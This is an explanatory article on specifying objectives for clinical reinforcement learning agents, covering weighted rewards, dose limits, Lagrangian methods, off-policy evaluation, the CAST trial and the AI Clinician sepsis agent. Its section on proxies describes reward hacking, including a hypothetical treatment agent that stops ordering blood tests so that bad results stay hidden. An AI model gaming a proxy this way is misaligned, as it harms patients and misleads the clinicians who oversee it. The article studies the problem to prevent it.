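# Specifying objectives for clinical reinforcement learning: weighted rewards, hard dose limits and proxy optimisation

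## How a treatment agent is given its objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical score. In medicine, researchers apply it to treatments that clinicians adjust repeatedly as a patient's condition changes, such as fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), ventilator settings, insulin and radiotherapy. They call the program the agent, its rule for choosing a treatment based on the patient's condition the policy, and the score the reward. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Anything the designers leave out of both the reward and any limits they place on the agent has no influence on that search. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of the field, describes writing rewards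 as a bottleneck that is partly empirical and partly a matter of values.

### One dosing decision as a Markov decision process

Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care have to decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) turned this decision into a learning problem using the records of 19,275 patients. They divided each stay into four-hour intervals, and the agent picks a dose of each treatment in every interval.

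The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The state is the patient's condition as the agent receives it, here 47 features that include vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. The action is the treatment. Gottesman and colleagues allowed five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor (none, or one of four bands taken from the doses that doctors had given), which makes 25 possible actions. The transition gives, for each state and action, the probability of every state the patient might be in four hours later. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the patient's history. For example, if the response to a vasopressor depends on the cumulative dose, a state that holds only the last dose is inadequate.

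The reward, in this example, is zero at every step until the last, when the agent receives a positive number if the patient survives and a negative one if the patient dies. The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The agent maximises the expected value of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Gottesman and colleagues used a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95 per interval. An average stay lasted 13 intervals, and 0.95¹³ is about 0.51, so survival at the end of such a stay is worth about 51 points at its start. Since 21 percent of patients died, the value of the doctors' policy is roughly 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30.

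The discount factor is part of the objective. At 0.95, the agent loses 51 points for a death after 13 intervals and 26 points for a death after 26 intervals, so it gains by postponing a death it cannot prevent. At 0.99, the penalties are about 88 and 77. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) note that the well-known sepsis agent Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018 used 0.99, and that a discount factor this high penalises late deaths almost as much as early ones.

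### Three ways to state the objective

**Rewards based on one outcome.** The designer of the survival reward above only has to choose an outcome and a date on which to check it. Komorowski and colleagues chose death within 90 days. Riachi and colleagues consider such rewards simpler and less prone to error than rewards built from clinical scores. But the agent may receive only one reward after 20 dosing decisions, so it needs data from many patients to learn which decisions mattered. The reward also ignores length of stay, cost and the burden of treatment, and it gives the same score to a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital with severe complications.

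**A weighted reward.** Here the designer adds up several benefits and harms, each multiplied by a weight. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, describe the usual pattern in medicine, which combines short-term rewards based on severity scores with a long-term reward for survival or recovery. One sepsis reward that Riachi and colleagues examine uses the SOFA score, a rating of organ failure in which higher is worse, and the level of lactate in the blood, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen. At each step the agent receives

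c₀ × (1 if SOFA is above zero and has not changed, otherwise 0) + c₁ × (change in SOFA) + c₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

and at the end +15 for survival or −15 for death. The function tanh flattens large changes, so that one extreme lactate reading cannot swamp the rest.

The designer now has to supply the list of terms, a scale for each, and the weights, which set how much a change in one term offsets a change in another. Suppose c₁ is −2. Leaving the discount aside, a rise of 15 SOFA points then lowers the total reward by 30, the same as the difference between survival and death. Any choice of c₁ implies an equivalence like this, though few clinicians would volunteer one. Zhao observes that weights reflect judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs, and wants researchers to vary them as a main analysis. If a small change in the weights produces a qualitatively different policy, Zhao's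 view is that the study has found a fault in the specification rather than a winning policy.

Designers sometimes add intermediate reward terms only to speed up learning, without meaning to change the goal. They can keep the best policy the same by choosing any function Φ of the patient's state, such as an estimated risk of death, and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at each step. Over a whole stay the intermediate values cancel, leaving only a term fixed by the patient's starting condition and one for the end, which the designer sets to zero. Riachi and colleagues point out that the SOFA and lactate terms do not have this form. Those terms change which policy is best, whether or not the designers intended it.

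Instead of weighting every harm in the reward, the designer can restrict some harms separately. A hard limit, such as a maximum dose, forbids an action or a state regardless of the reward. An expected-cost limit caps the average harm across all patients and steps, so single cases may exceed it. A Markov decision process with limits on expected cost is called a constrained Markov decision process. Designers can also add a shield, a separate check that blocks or replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes before it reaches the patient. With limits, the designer does not have to decide how much hypoglycaemia to accept for a given improvement in average glucose, but must choose a measure of the harm and a threshold for it.

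The choice between these kinds of limit matters most for rare, severe events. Zhao warns that a ceiling on average cost may be insufficient for them. Zhao also warns against writing a strict clinical exclusion merely as a large negative reward, because enough expected benefit can outweigh any finite penalty.

Real designs often combine these forms. Cheng and colleagues (2019), as described by Riachi and colleagues, gave their agent for ordering blood tests four separate objectives: changes in SOFA score, useful changes of treatment, information gained, and cost. They tuned a tolerance for each objective so that the agent ordered about as many tests as clinicians had. They then added a rule, in line with clinical protocols, that prompts a test when nobody has ordered it for 24 hours.

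### Proxies and clinical intent

Clinical intent is what clinicians and patients want from a treatment, whether or not the objective includes it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in its place. SOFA and lactate are proxies for recovery. Survival at 90 days is a much better proxy but still incomplete, because patients also care about the condition they survive in. Zhao writes that in hospitals, a reward for short stays can favour premature discharge, and a reward for adherence can fail to reflect whether the treatment does any good.

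Limits do not remove the problem, because the capped harm may itself be a proxy. A clinically plausible reward can have the same problem, as the SOFA term in the blood-test agent shows. Ordering a test does not directly lower a patient's SOFA score. Riachi and colleagues explain that doctors test very ill patients more often and those patients' scores stay high, so the reward penalises frequent testing in the patients who most need it.

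Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on a proxy but does badly at what the proxy was meant to capture. In a common example, an agent in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the track. It learned to circle one spot where targets kept reappearing and never finished the race. Riachi and colleagues imagine a medical equivalent, an agent that chooses which tests to order and loses reward when results are bad. Such an agent might stop ordering the blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection, without any intention to deceive, because fewer bad results mean a higher score.

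### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medical researchers faced this problem long before machine learning. Trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or physical sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The best-known warning against trusting one is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and those who do have a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, but nobody knew whether this saved lives. CAST tested whether it did, using encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

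Patients qualified if they had at least six extra ventricular beats an hour, with no symptoms or mild ones, between six days and two years after a heart attack. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people entered a first phase in which doctors adjusted the drug and checked its effect with a portable heart monitor. A drug suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75 percent), and only these patients went on to the randomised comparison of active drug with placebo. The trial therefore tested the surrogate under favourable conditions, since a drug had already improved it in every patient compared.

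After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) puts survival at one year at 90 percent on the drugs and 95 percent on placebo. A later review, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports that moricizine went on to a second trial, which also ended early after patients on the drug had an excess of cardiac deaths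 in their first two weeks of treatment.

The extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them with drugs failed as a treatment because the drugs also provoked dangerous rhythms. An agent rewarded for each suppressed beat would have learned to prescribe these drugs.

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (*The American Journal of Cardiology*, 1990) reports that the earlier pharmaceutical database on encainide and flecainide, which covered more than 3,000 patients, gave no indication of this effect. The effect was found only in a randomised trial that counted deaths.

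### Learning from records, and grading with the same reward

Most treatment agents never face a trial of that kind. Some learn in a simulator, a computer model of the patient, where they can try a bad dose thousands of times and observe the result without hurting anyone. The quality of what they learn depends on the quality of the model. Most learn offline, from records of past treatment. *medR* (2026), a paper on reward design, points out that without exploration, designers cannot check a reward by letting the agent act on it and watching what happens.

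Offline learning also produces errors that are easy to mistake for errors in the reward. Gottesman and colleagues found that agents trained for survival tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The researchers traced the error to gaps in the data. The records contained almost no untreated patients in that condition, so the algorithm rated not treating them above treatments with known poor results. In another experiment, the agent could only decide whether to intubate, and it intubated noticeably more often than clinicians did. The researchers attributed the excess to the lack of other actions, and it disappeared once the agent could also give fluids and vasopressors.

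Before anyone tries a policy on patients, researchers estimate how it would have performed, a step called off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, reweights the old records so that they resemble what the new policy would have produced:

estimated value = average over patients of (w × R)

R is the total reward in a patient's record. The weight w is the probability of that patient's whole sequence of treatments under the new policy, divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. The weight is large for patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have, and small or zero for the rest.

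In practice, few patients' treatment matches the learned policy. Of 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of 25 had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the only patients who matched it were well enough to need neither drug. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same danger for an agent that withholds treatment from critical patients, and therefore omits statistical off-policy evaluation.

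More data would ease these difficulties but would not correct an error in the reward, because R in the formula is the reward on which the agent trained. Even with unlimited records and a perfect estimator, the result would be the policy's true expected reward, which is the quantity that training had maximised. An accurate count of suppressed abnormal heartbeats would have given encainide a high score.

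Changing only the reward can also change the estimate. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke drugs in a registry of 129,000 patients, the estimated gain over current practice rose from 0.0069 to 0.0101 when the researchers added an intermediate term to the reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that off-policy evaluation tests a reward only through the policy it induces, so a disappointing estimate may not show whether the reward or the learning was at fault.

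Researchers can partly avoid this circularity by grading a policy on outcomes that its reward did not contain, provided the records include them. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared agents trained on different sepsis rewards. They rejected standard off-policy evaluation because it would have scored each agent by its own reward, a problem they call "reward circularity". Instead, they measured how far doctors' doses departed from each policy's recommendations and related that distance to deaths, days free of organ support and other outcomes.

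Gottesman and colleagues had already demonstrated a weakness in this kind of comparison. When they plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses, mortality was lowest where doctors had agreed with the learned policy. However, a random policy and a policy of never treating produced much the same curve, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Tan and colleagues adjusted for initial severity and found only weak or inconsistent associations for a random policy, which offers some reassurance, but they did not test a policy of never treating.

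## When a weight and a limit give the same treatment, and when they do not

A designer who wants an agent to avoid toxic doses can subtract toxicity from the reward or set a limit on it. Sometimes both methods lead to the same treatment. The table uses an invented drug with three doses to show when they differ. Benefit is in arbitrary points, and toxicity is the percentage of patients who have a serious toxic effect. The last three columns give the benefit minus w times the toxicity, for three values of the weight w.

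| Dose | Benefit | Toxicity | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Medium | 8 | 5% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| High | 10 | 12% | 7.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

With a weighted reward, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

B(π) − w × T(π)

where B(π) is the expected benefit and T(π) the expected toxicity in percentage points. In a longer treatment, both are discounted sums over all the steps. The medium dose beats the low dose if 8 − 5w is greater than 5 − w, which means w below 0.75. It beats the high dose if 8 − 5w is greater than 10 − 12w, which means w above 0.286. Any weight between those values selects it.

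In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent instead has to

maximise B(π) subject to T(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. With d at 5 percent the high dose is out, and the medium dose is the better of the other two. If there are several harms, the designer adds a weighted term for each one to the first formula, or a limit for each one to the second.

In this case many weights reproduce the limit equally well, but a weight of 0.5 does not by itself show that toxicity will be 5 percent. Raising w from 0.28 to 0.29 cuts toxicity from 12 percent to 5 percent, while raising it from 0.29 to 0.74 changes nothing. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) note in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a weight has no straightforward relation to the level of harm in the final policy. They think tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

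### Rewards that leave the choice of dose alone

The potential-based reward terms described earlier, γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state), have no effect on which treatment is best, however large the designer makes them. If Φ is set to zero at the end of the stay, their discounted sum is −Φ(first state), which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on the patient's condition on arrival. The terms therefore shift every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including among those that satisfy a given limit.

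Suppose one patient's SOFA score goes from 10 to 6, back to 10 and down to 6 again, while another's falls steadily from 10 to 6. A reward of one point for each point of improvement, with no penalty for deterioration, gives 8 for the first patient and 4 for the second. An agent could therefore increase its reward by letting patients relapse. If the reward is instead the change in Φ, where Φ is minus the SOFA score, and there is no discount, the agent receives 4 for each patient's net improvement and 6 at the end, when Φ returns to zero. The total is 10 for any patient who arrives with a score of 10.

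This guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which an algorithm that learns from limited records may still miss. Shaping also does not fix a poor original reward. A designer cannot use shaping terms to discourage toxicity, because their total is the same whether or not a toxic effect occurs.

### A weight that training adjusts

Instead of choosing a weight for toxicity, the designer can choose the limit and let training find the weight. The usual method starts from the Lagrangian, a formula that joins the objective and the limit:

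L(π, λ) = B(π) − λ × (T(π) − d)

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. For any fixed λ, the part λd is a constant, so the policy that maximises L also maximises the weighted reward with w equal to λ. Training alternates between improving the policy for the present λ and updating λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (T(π) − d), or zero if the result is negative

Here η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the limit, which rises while harm exceeds the limit and can fall once the policy is safely under it.

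With the three doses, a limit of 5 percent and a step size of 0.05, training might begin at λ = 0. The agent chooses the high dose, whose toxicity is 7 points over the limit, so λ rises to 0.35. At that value the medium dose is best, and λ stops changing because the medium dose's toxicity equals the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning researchers should use constrained methods whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. In one example, at least half of a neural network's connections had to be removed. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. In another, a classifier had to give one category an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty values across six orders of magnitude, and none reached the target exactly. When they used the same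 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. The multiplier method was 84 percent accurate at the target, compared with 74 percent for the closest penalty that met the requirement.

These are small problems, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. The advantage they demonstrate is in tuning. A badly chosen weight changes the objective, whereas a badly chosen step size makes training slow or unstable but leaves the designer's limit in place.

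Multipliers also have a well-known tendency to rise too late, overshoot and swing back, because they respond to violations that have already happened. To damp these swings, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used a method from control engineering in which the update also reacts to the size of the present violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still treats oscillation as a problem to solve and uses a more elaborate controller, which has been tested extensively only in simulation.

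A clinical agent that learns offline harms nobody while its multiplier swings, but each update depends on T(π), the toxicity of a policy that no doctor has followed, and training has to estimate it from old records. If none of the 25 or so matching patients in the Gottesman test data had suffered a toxic effect, the true risk could still be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The multiplier could settle using such an estimate while the true risk remained well above a 5 percent limit.

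### A dose that no weight selects

If the medium dose has a benefit of 6 instead of 8, it beats the low dose only when w is below 0.25 and the high dose only when w is above 0.571. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent never gives the medium dose. It gives the high dose when w is below 0.455 and the low dose when w is above 0.455. A limit of 5 percent on each patient's risk still selects the medium dose, because it rules out the high dose and the medium dose's benefit of 6 is greater than the low dose's 5.

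On a graph of benefit against toxicity, the medium dose now lies below the straight line joining the other two. A weighted sum can select only points on the upper edge of the graph, so no weight selects the medium dose. Ramirez and colleagues show the same failure in the problem of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some level between 0 and 1. With a penalty weight below 1, the solution is the same as if there were no limit. With a weight above 1, sin x falls to zero, which makes cos x larger than the limit requires. The correct answer lies between these extremes, and no fixed weight produces it.

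If the 5 percent limit applies to average toxicity across patients (an expected-cost limit), the best policy is instead to give the high dose to a random 36 percent of patients (four in eleven) and the low dose to the rest. Average toxicity is then (4 × 12 + 7 × 1) / 11 = 5 percent, and the mean benefit is 6.8, compared with 6 for the medium dose. However, each patient given the high dose faces a 12 percent risk.

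Mixing also explains a theorem that seems to contradict the example. Paternain and colleagues proved that weights and expected-cost limits give the same set of best trade-offs. They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. Benefit and harm are averages weighted by those frequencies, and any two policies can be mixed to produce a third whose frequencies lie at any chosen point between theirs. The curve of the best benefit at each limit therefore has no dents, and each point on it corresponds to some weight, which is 0.455 in the dose example. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that satisfies every limit with room to spare.

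At a weight of 0.455, the low dose, the high dose and every mixture of them score the same, about 4.5, so the weighted reward gives the agent no reason to choose the mixture that meets the limit over giving everybody the high dose. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a simple patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remainder as possible at a base between them. The best policy picks at random between the two available moves at every step, but no fixed combination of rewards ensures that an agent learns it.

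Adjusting the multiplier does not solve the problem either. With the three doses and the same step size as before, λ rises from 0 to 0.35 and then 0.70, falls to 0.50 and then 0.30, rises again, and eventually repeats a cycle of eleven values. The agent gives the high dose at four of these values and the low dose at seven, so toxicity averages exactly 5 percent over the cycle. But whenever training stops, the final policy gives everyone the high dose or everyone the low dose.

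Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multiplier after training, while the agent is in use, and include its current value in the state. They prove that the agent's actions then satisfy the limits in the long run and come close to the best achievable reward. A hospital using this method for the three doses would treat two identical patients differently because of the order in which they arrived.

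The disagreement over weights thus depends partly on whether choosing treatments at random is acceptable. If it is, and the limit applies to an average, a suitable weight always exists in theory. If similar patients must receive similar treatment, there may be good options that no weight would select. This problem is likely to be smaller when patients vary a lot, because an agent can reach intermediate levels of average harm by giving different doses to different kinds of patient.

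The theoretical equivalence can also fail when a limit has to hold under more than one transition model. Designers who are unsure of their model, as is normal when an agent learns from patchy hospital records, may require the limit to hold under the worst of several plausible models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small counterexample in which the weighted and constrained problems have different best values under this requirement. The difference disappears when there is only one plausible model.

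### What exactly a limit restricts

"No more than 5 percent toxicity" can mean several things. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven formal versions. The differences that matter most for treatment are these:

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit | The average harm over all patients and steps |
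| Limit on the probability of harm | The chance that harm occurs at any point in a patient's treatment |
| Budget for each patient | The total harm or dose that any one patient accumulates |
| Per-step hard limit | Every single action or state |

Expected-cost limits are the most common, largely because they have the same mathematical form as the reward and so suit the Lagrangian method. Because they constrain only the average, a policy can meet them while concentrating harm on some patients. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern on a simulated double pendulum, where two standard algorithms kept the average cost within its limit but favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. A few runs resembled those of an agent trained with no limit.

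The length of treatment matters too. If the intervals are independent, a 5 percent risk of a toxic event in each four-hour interval gives a 49 percent chance of at least one such event over 13 intervals, the average length of a sepsis stay in the Gottesman data.

A designer can keep the chance of any unsafe interval during a stay to at most 5 percent by limiting the expected number of unsafe intervals to 0.05, since the probability that something happens at least once is never greater than the average number of times it happens. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as an ordinary expected-cost limit. If δ is the permitted probability and there are N steps, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/N and each safe step costs −δ/N. The total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, and its average must be zero or less. Discounting weakens the guarantee slightly unless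 the designer tightens the limit to compensate.

The method can be much stricter than necessary when unsafe intervals come in runs. If 0.5 percent of patients have ten unsafe intervals each and the rest have none, the expected number of unsafe intervals per patient is 0.05, which is ten times the probability that a patient has any.

Harm can also occur between an agent's actions. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability that a patient leaves the safe region at any moment, including between clinical checks. The agent chooses how much treatment to give and when to check the patient next, within a maximum number of checks. A stricter condition at each check provides a margin for what may happen before the next one. In the paper's experiments, letting the agent choose the timing improved both safety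 and the effect of treatment compared with evenly spaced checks.

A budget for each patient suits harms that accumulate, such as the total dose of a toxic chemotherapy drug. The agent then needs to know how much of the budget is left, so Sootla and colleagues add that amount to the state. They also replace the normal objective with a large penalty once the budget runs out. On a pendulum task, every test run of their agents stayed within budget, while the standard methods sometimes exceeded it. On a harder simulated robot task, a few of their runs still exceeded the budget, and average performance was worse. The penalty is infinite in their theory but must be finite in a computer. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced violations, while penalties of 10,000 and above produced extra outliers, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

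Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, so that toxicity can be penalised more heavily for a frail patient than for a robust one. A neural network has to supply these multipliers. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such networks oscillate more than a single multiplier does. They can penalise safe states too heavily when those states resemble dangerous ones, and later training can remove the penalty from states that are still dangerous. In a clinic, the first error would mean undertreating patients who only look high-risk. The paper proposes a more stable training method.

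Per-step hard limits are simplest to enforce when they apply to the action itself. An action mask removes forbidden doses before the agent chooses, whereas a shield acts on the dose the agent has chosen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes both methods and calls both shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software tool for small grid worlds that lets researchers apply a mask at every step of training, so the agent never takes a forbidden action and learns the best policy that uses only the remaining actions. If researchers add a shield only after training, the agent may have learned a policy that depends on doses the shield blocks.

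Masking doses above a fixed maximum requires no knowledge of the patient. Masking or shielding against a bad state, such as low blood glucose, requires predicting which doses lead to it. The grid-world tool computes its masks from an exact model of the environment. Nobody has an exact model of a patient, so in medicine the reliability of any guarantee against a bad state depends on how accurate the predictions are.

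Wachi and colleagues observe that limits which must hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward than limits on an average.

### When toxicity triples

In this example, patients whose failing kidneys clear the drug slowly have triple the toxicity at each dose, or 3, 15 and 36 percent. With the original benefits of 5, 8 and 10 and a weight of 0.5, the low dose scores 3.5, the medium dose 0.5 and the high dose −8. The agent therefore gives these patients the low dose, whereas it gave ordinary patients the medium dose under the same objective.

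Suppose another designer had capped the dose at medium, which keeps toxicity at 5 percent for ordinary patients, and had left toxicity out of the reward. That agent would still give the medium dose, because it has the most benefit of the permitted doses, and 15 percent of these patients would suffer toxic effects. The cap uses dose as a proxy for toxicity, and the relation between the two has changed.

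A 5 percent limit on each patient's risk would have selected the low dose, as the weight did. A 5 percent limit on the average risk within this group would let the agent give one patient in six the medium dose, which carries a 15 percent risk. Of the limits considered here, a clinician would probably mean the one on each patient's own risk.

However, both the weight and the limit on individual risk rely on an estimate of toxicity for patients with failing kidneys. If the state leaves out kidney function, or the records contain few such patients, an agent with a weight of 0.5 treats them like everyone else and causes toxic effects in 15 percent of them. A separate, lower dose cap for these patients would protect them whatever the agent had learned about toxicity. This is the main advantage of hard dose limits, but somebody must foresee the group and write the rule.

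### Arguments for weights and for limits

A limit does nothing to discourage harm below its threshold. Suppose the medium dose had a benefit of 5.1, only 0.1 more than the low dose, and the high dose were unavailable. Under a 5 percent limit, the agent would choose the medium dose for that small gain, raising toxicity from 1 percent to 5 percent. With a weight of 0.5, it would stay at the low dose. A 5 percent limit also rules out a risk of 5.1 percent but puts no penalty on one of 4.9 percent, although clinicians would see little difference between them.

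Ramirez and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They think penalties may be better for soft preferences and for proxy quantities without a clear threshold. Much of what clinical agents optimise is of this kind. For example, few doctors could name a SOFA score that must never occur, though all would prefer a lower one.

One argument for limits is that people can state and check them. A hospital committee can discuss whether 5 percent toxicity is acceptable, but it cannot interpret a weight of 0.5 without knowing how benefit is scaled. Ramirez and colleagues add that limits make decisions more accountable. Raising a limit from 5 to 8 percent visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a weight may have the same effect on patients, but it looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated level to check the result against.

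A weight also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm. At w = 0.5, a new dose with a benefit of 20 and a toxicity of 25 percent would score 7.5 and replace the medium dose, which scores 5.5. For some patients with a fatal disease, that could be the right decision. If the hospital would never accept 25 percent toxicity, it needs a limit, which is why Zhao objects to writing clinical exclusions as large negative rewards.

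Ramirez and colleagues recommend using penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. Toxicity often calls for both, since less is always better and some levels are unacceptable. A designer can combine a weight of 0.5 with a 5 percent limit on each patient's risk. This rules out the 25 percent dose, and it also rules out accepting 4 more points of toxicity for a benefit of 0.1. The designer has to choose two numbers instead of one, and the agent still has to estimate each patient's risk.

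### When no treatment satisfies every limit

Suppose some patients are so frail that toxicity is six times the normal level, at 6, 30 and 72 percent for the three doses. No dose satisfies a 5 percent limit. With a weight of 0.5 instead of a limit, the agent gives the low dose, which scores 2, without alerting anyone that its toxicity is higher than the hospital would have accepted.

For the frail patients, even the low dose exceeds the limit, so a constrained agent has no correct answer. An action mask would remove every dose, and a shield would have no safe dose to substitute. If the agent trained only on these patients, the multiplier would keep rising with every update. Ramirez and colleagues note that such endless growth is a useful sign of an impossible requirement. An average limit over a mixed population gives no such sign, because the many ordinary patients can offset the few frail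 ones. The theorems of Paternain and colleagues and of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not apply here, because both assume that some policy satisfies every limit with a margin.

Adding "no treatment" to the list, with no toxicity and no benefit, lets the agent meet the limit. The agent then withholds the drug from the frailest patients, even if the untreated disease is more dangerous than a 6 percent risk of toxicity. Limits can also conflict. A maximum vasopressor dose and a minimum blood pressure are both reasonable, but the agent cannot meet both limits for a patient whose pressure stays below the minimum at the maximum dose. The designer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority, or have the agent refer the decision to a clinician.

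One compromise is to penalise only the part of the risk that exceeds the limit:

benefit − w × (toxicity − 5, or zero if toxicity is below 5)

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism because they consider them a sound and long-established way to solve constrained problems. With a penalty weight of 1, the frail patients receive the low dose, which is one point over the limit and scores 4. The same formula solves the earlier problem, in which the medium dose had a benefit of 6. The medium dose incurs no penalty there and scores 6, compared with 5 for the low dose and 3 for the high dose.

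The penalty works only if the designer applies it to an estimate of each patient's risk. If the designer instead penalises the agent for each toxic event, the average penalty is again proportional to the risk of toxicity. The objective is then an ordinary weighted reward, and the agent never selects the medium dose.

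## Sepsis: adding penalties to a survival reward

The best-known reinforcement learning agent for treating sepsis was first rewarded only for survival. Four years later, some of its designers retrained it with penalties for dangerous doses and counted how many of those doses it still recommended.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built their agent from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour intervals and recorded 48 variables in each. A clustering algorithm sorted these readings into 750 groups of similar patients, which served as the states. As in the Gottesman study, the agent chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor and received +100 for survival at 90 days or −100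 for death, but the discount factor was 0.99. The reward did not depend on blood pressure.

The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often patients moved between states under each treatment. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which restricted the agent to treatments that doctors had used in similar patients. This was a kind of hard limit, but it excluded rare treatments, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

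They trained 500 versions of the agent, picked one by its estimated value on held-out Boston patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals, where the available outcome was death in hospital. Using importance sampling, they estimated the value of the agent's policy at 84.5 and the clinicians' policy at 56.9. The agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Clinicians in the test hospitals gave vasopressors 17 percent of the time, and the agent would have given them 30 percent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. They called for prospective trials before any clinical use. Imperial College London titled its announcement *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

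The value of 84.5 is hard to believe when converted into deaths. Stays in the Boston data averaged about 14 intervals, and 0.99¹⁴ is about 0.87. If stays elsewhere were similar, a value of 56.9 corresponds to about 17 percent mortality, close to the 16.4 percent of test patients who died in hospital. A value of 84.5 corresponds to mortality below 2 percent. Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed.

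### Criticisms of the agent, and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) gave the most detailed critique in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this result came from a bias in the estimator, since only the healthiest patients go without both drugs. They argued that their own agent could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

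The reply shows that the agent did not get its score simply by withholding treatment, but not that the score was accurate, since the same estimator produced both results. Three of the AI Clinician's designers had also co-written the Gottesman paper, which had already reported this bias. To keep more patients in the calculation, the 2018 study evaluated a softened policy that follows the agent's recommendation 99 percent of the time and picks another action the other 1 percent. But if that 1 percent is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, each mismatch makes a patient's weight more than 2,000 times smaller than a match with an equally common treatment would. More recent work also has this difficulty. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, one estimate for 44,894 stroke patients had the precision of a sample of about 94.

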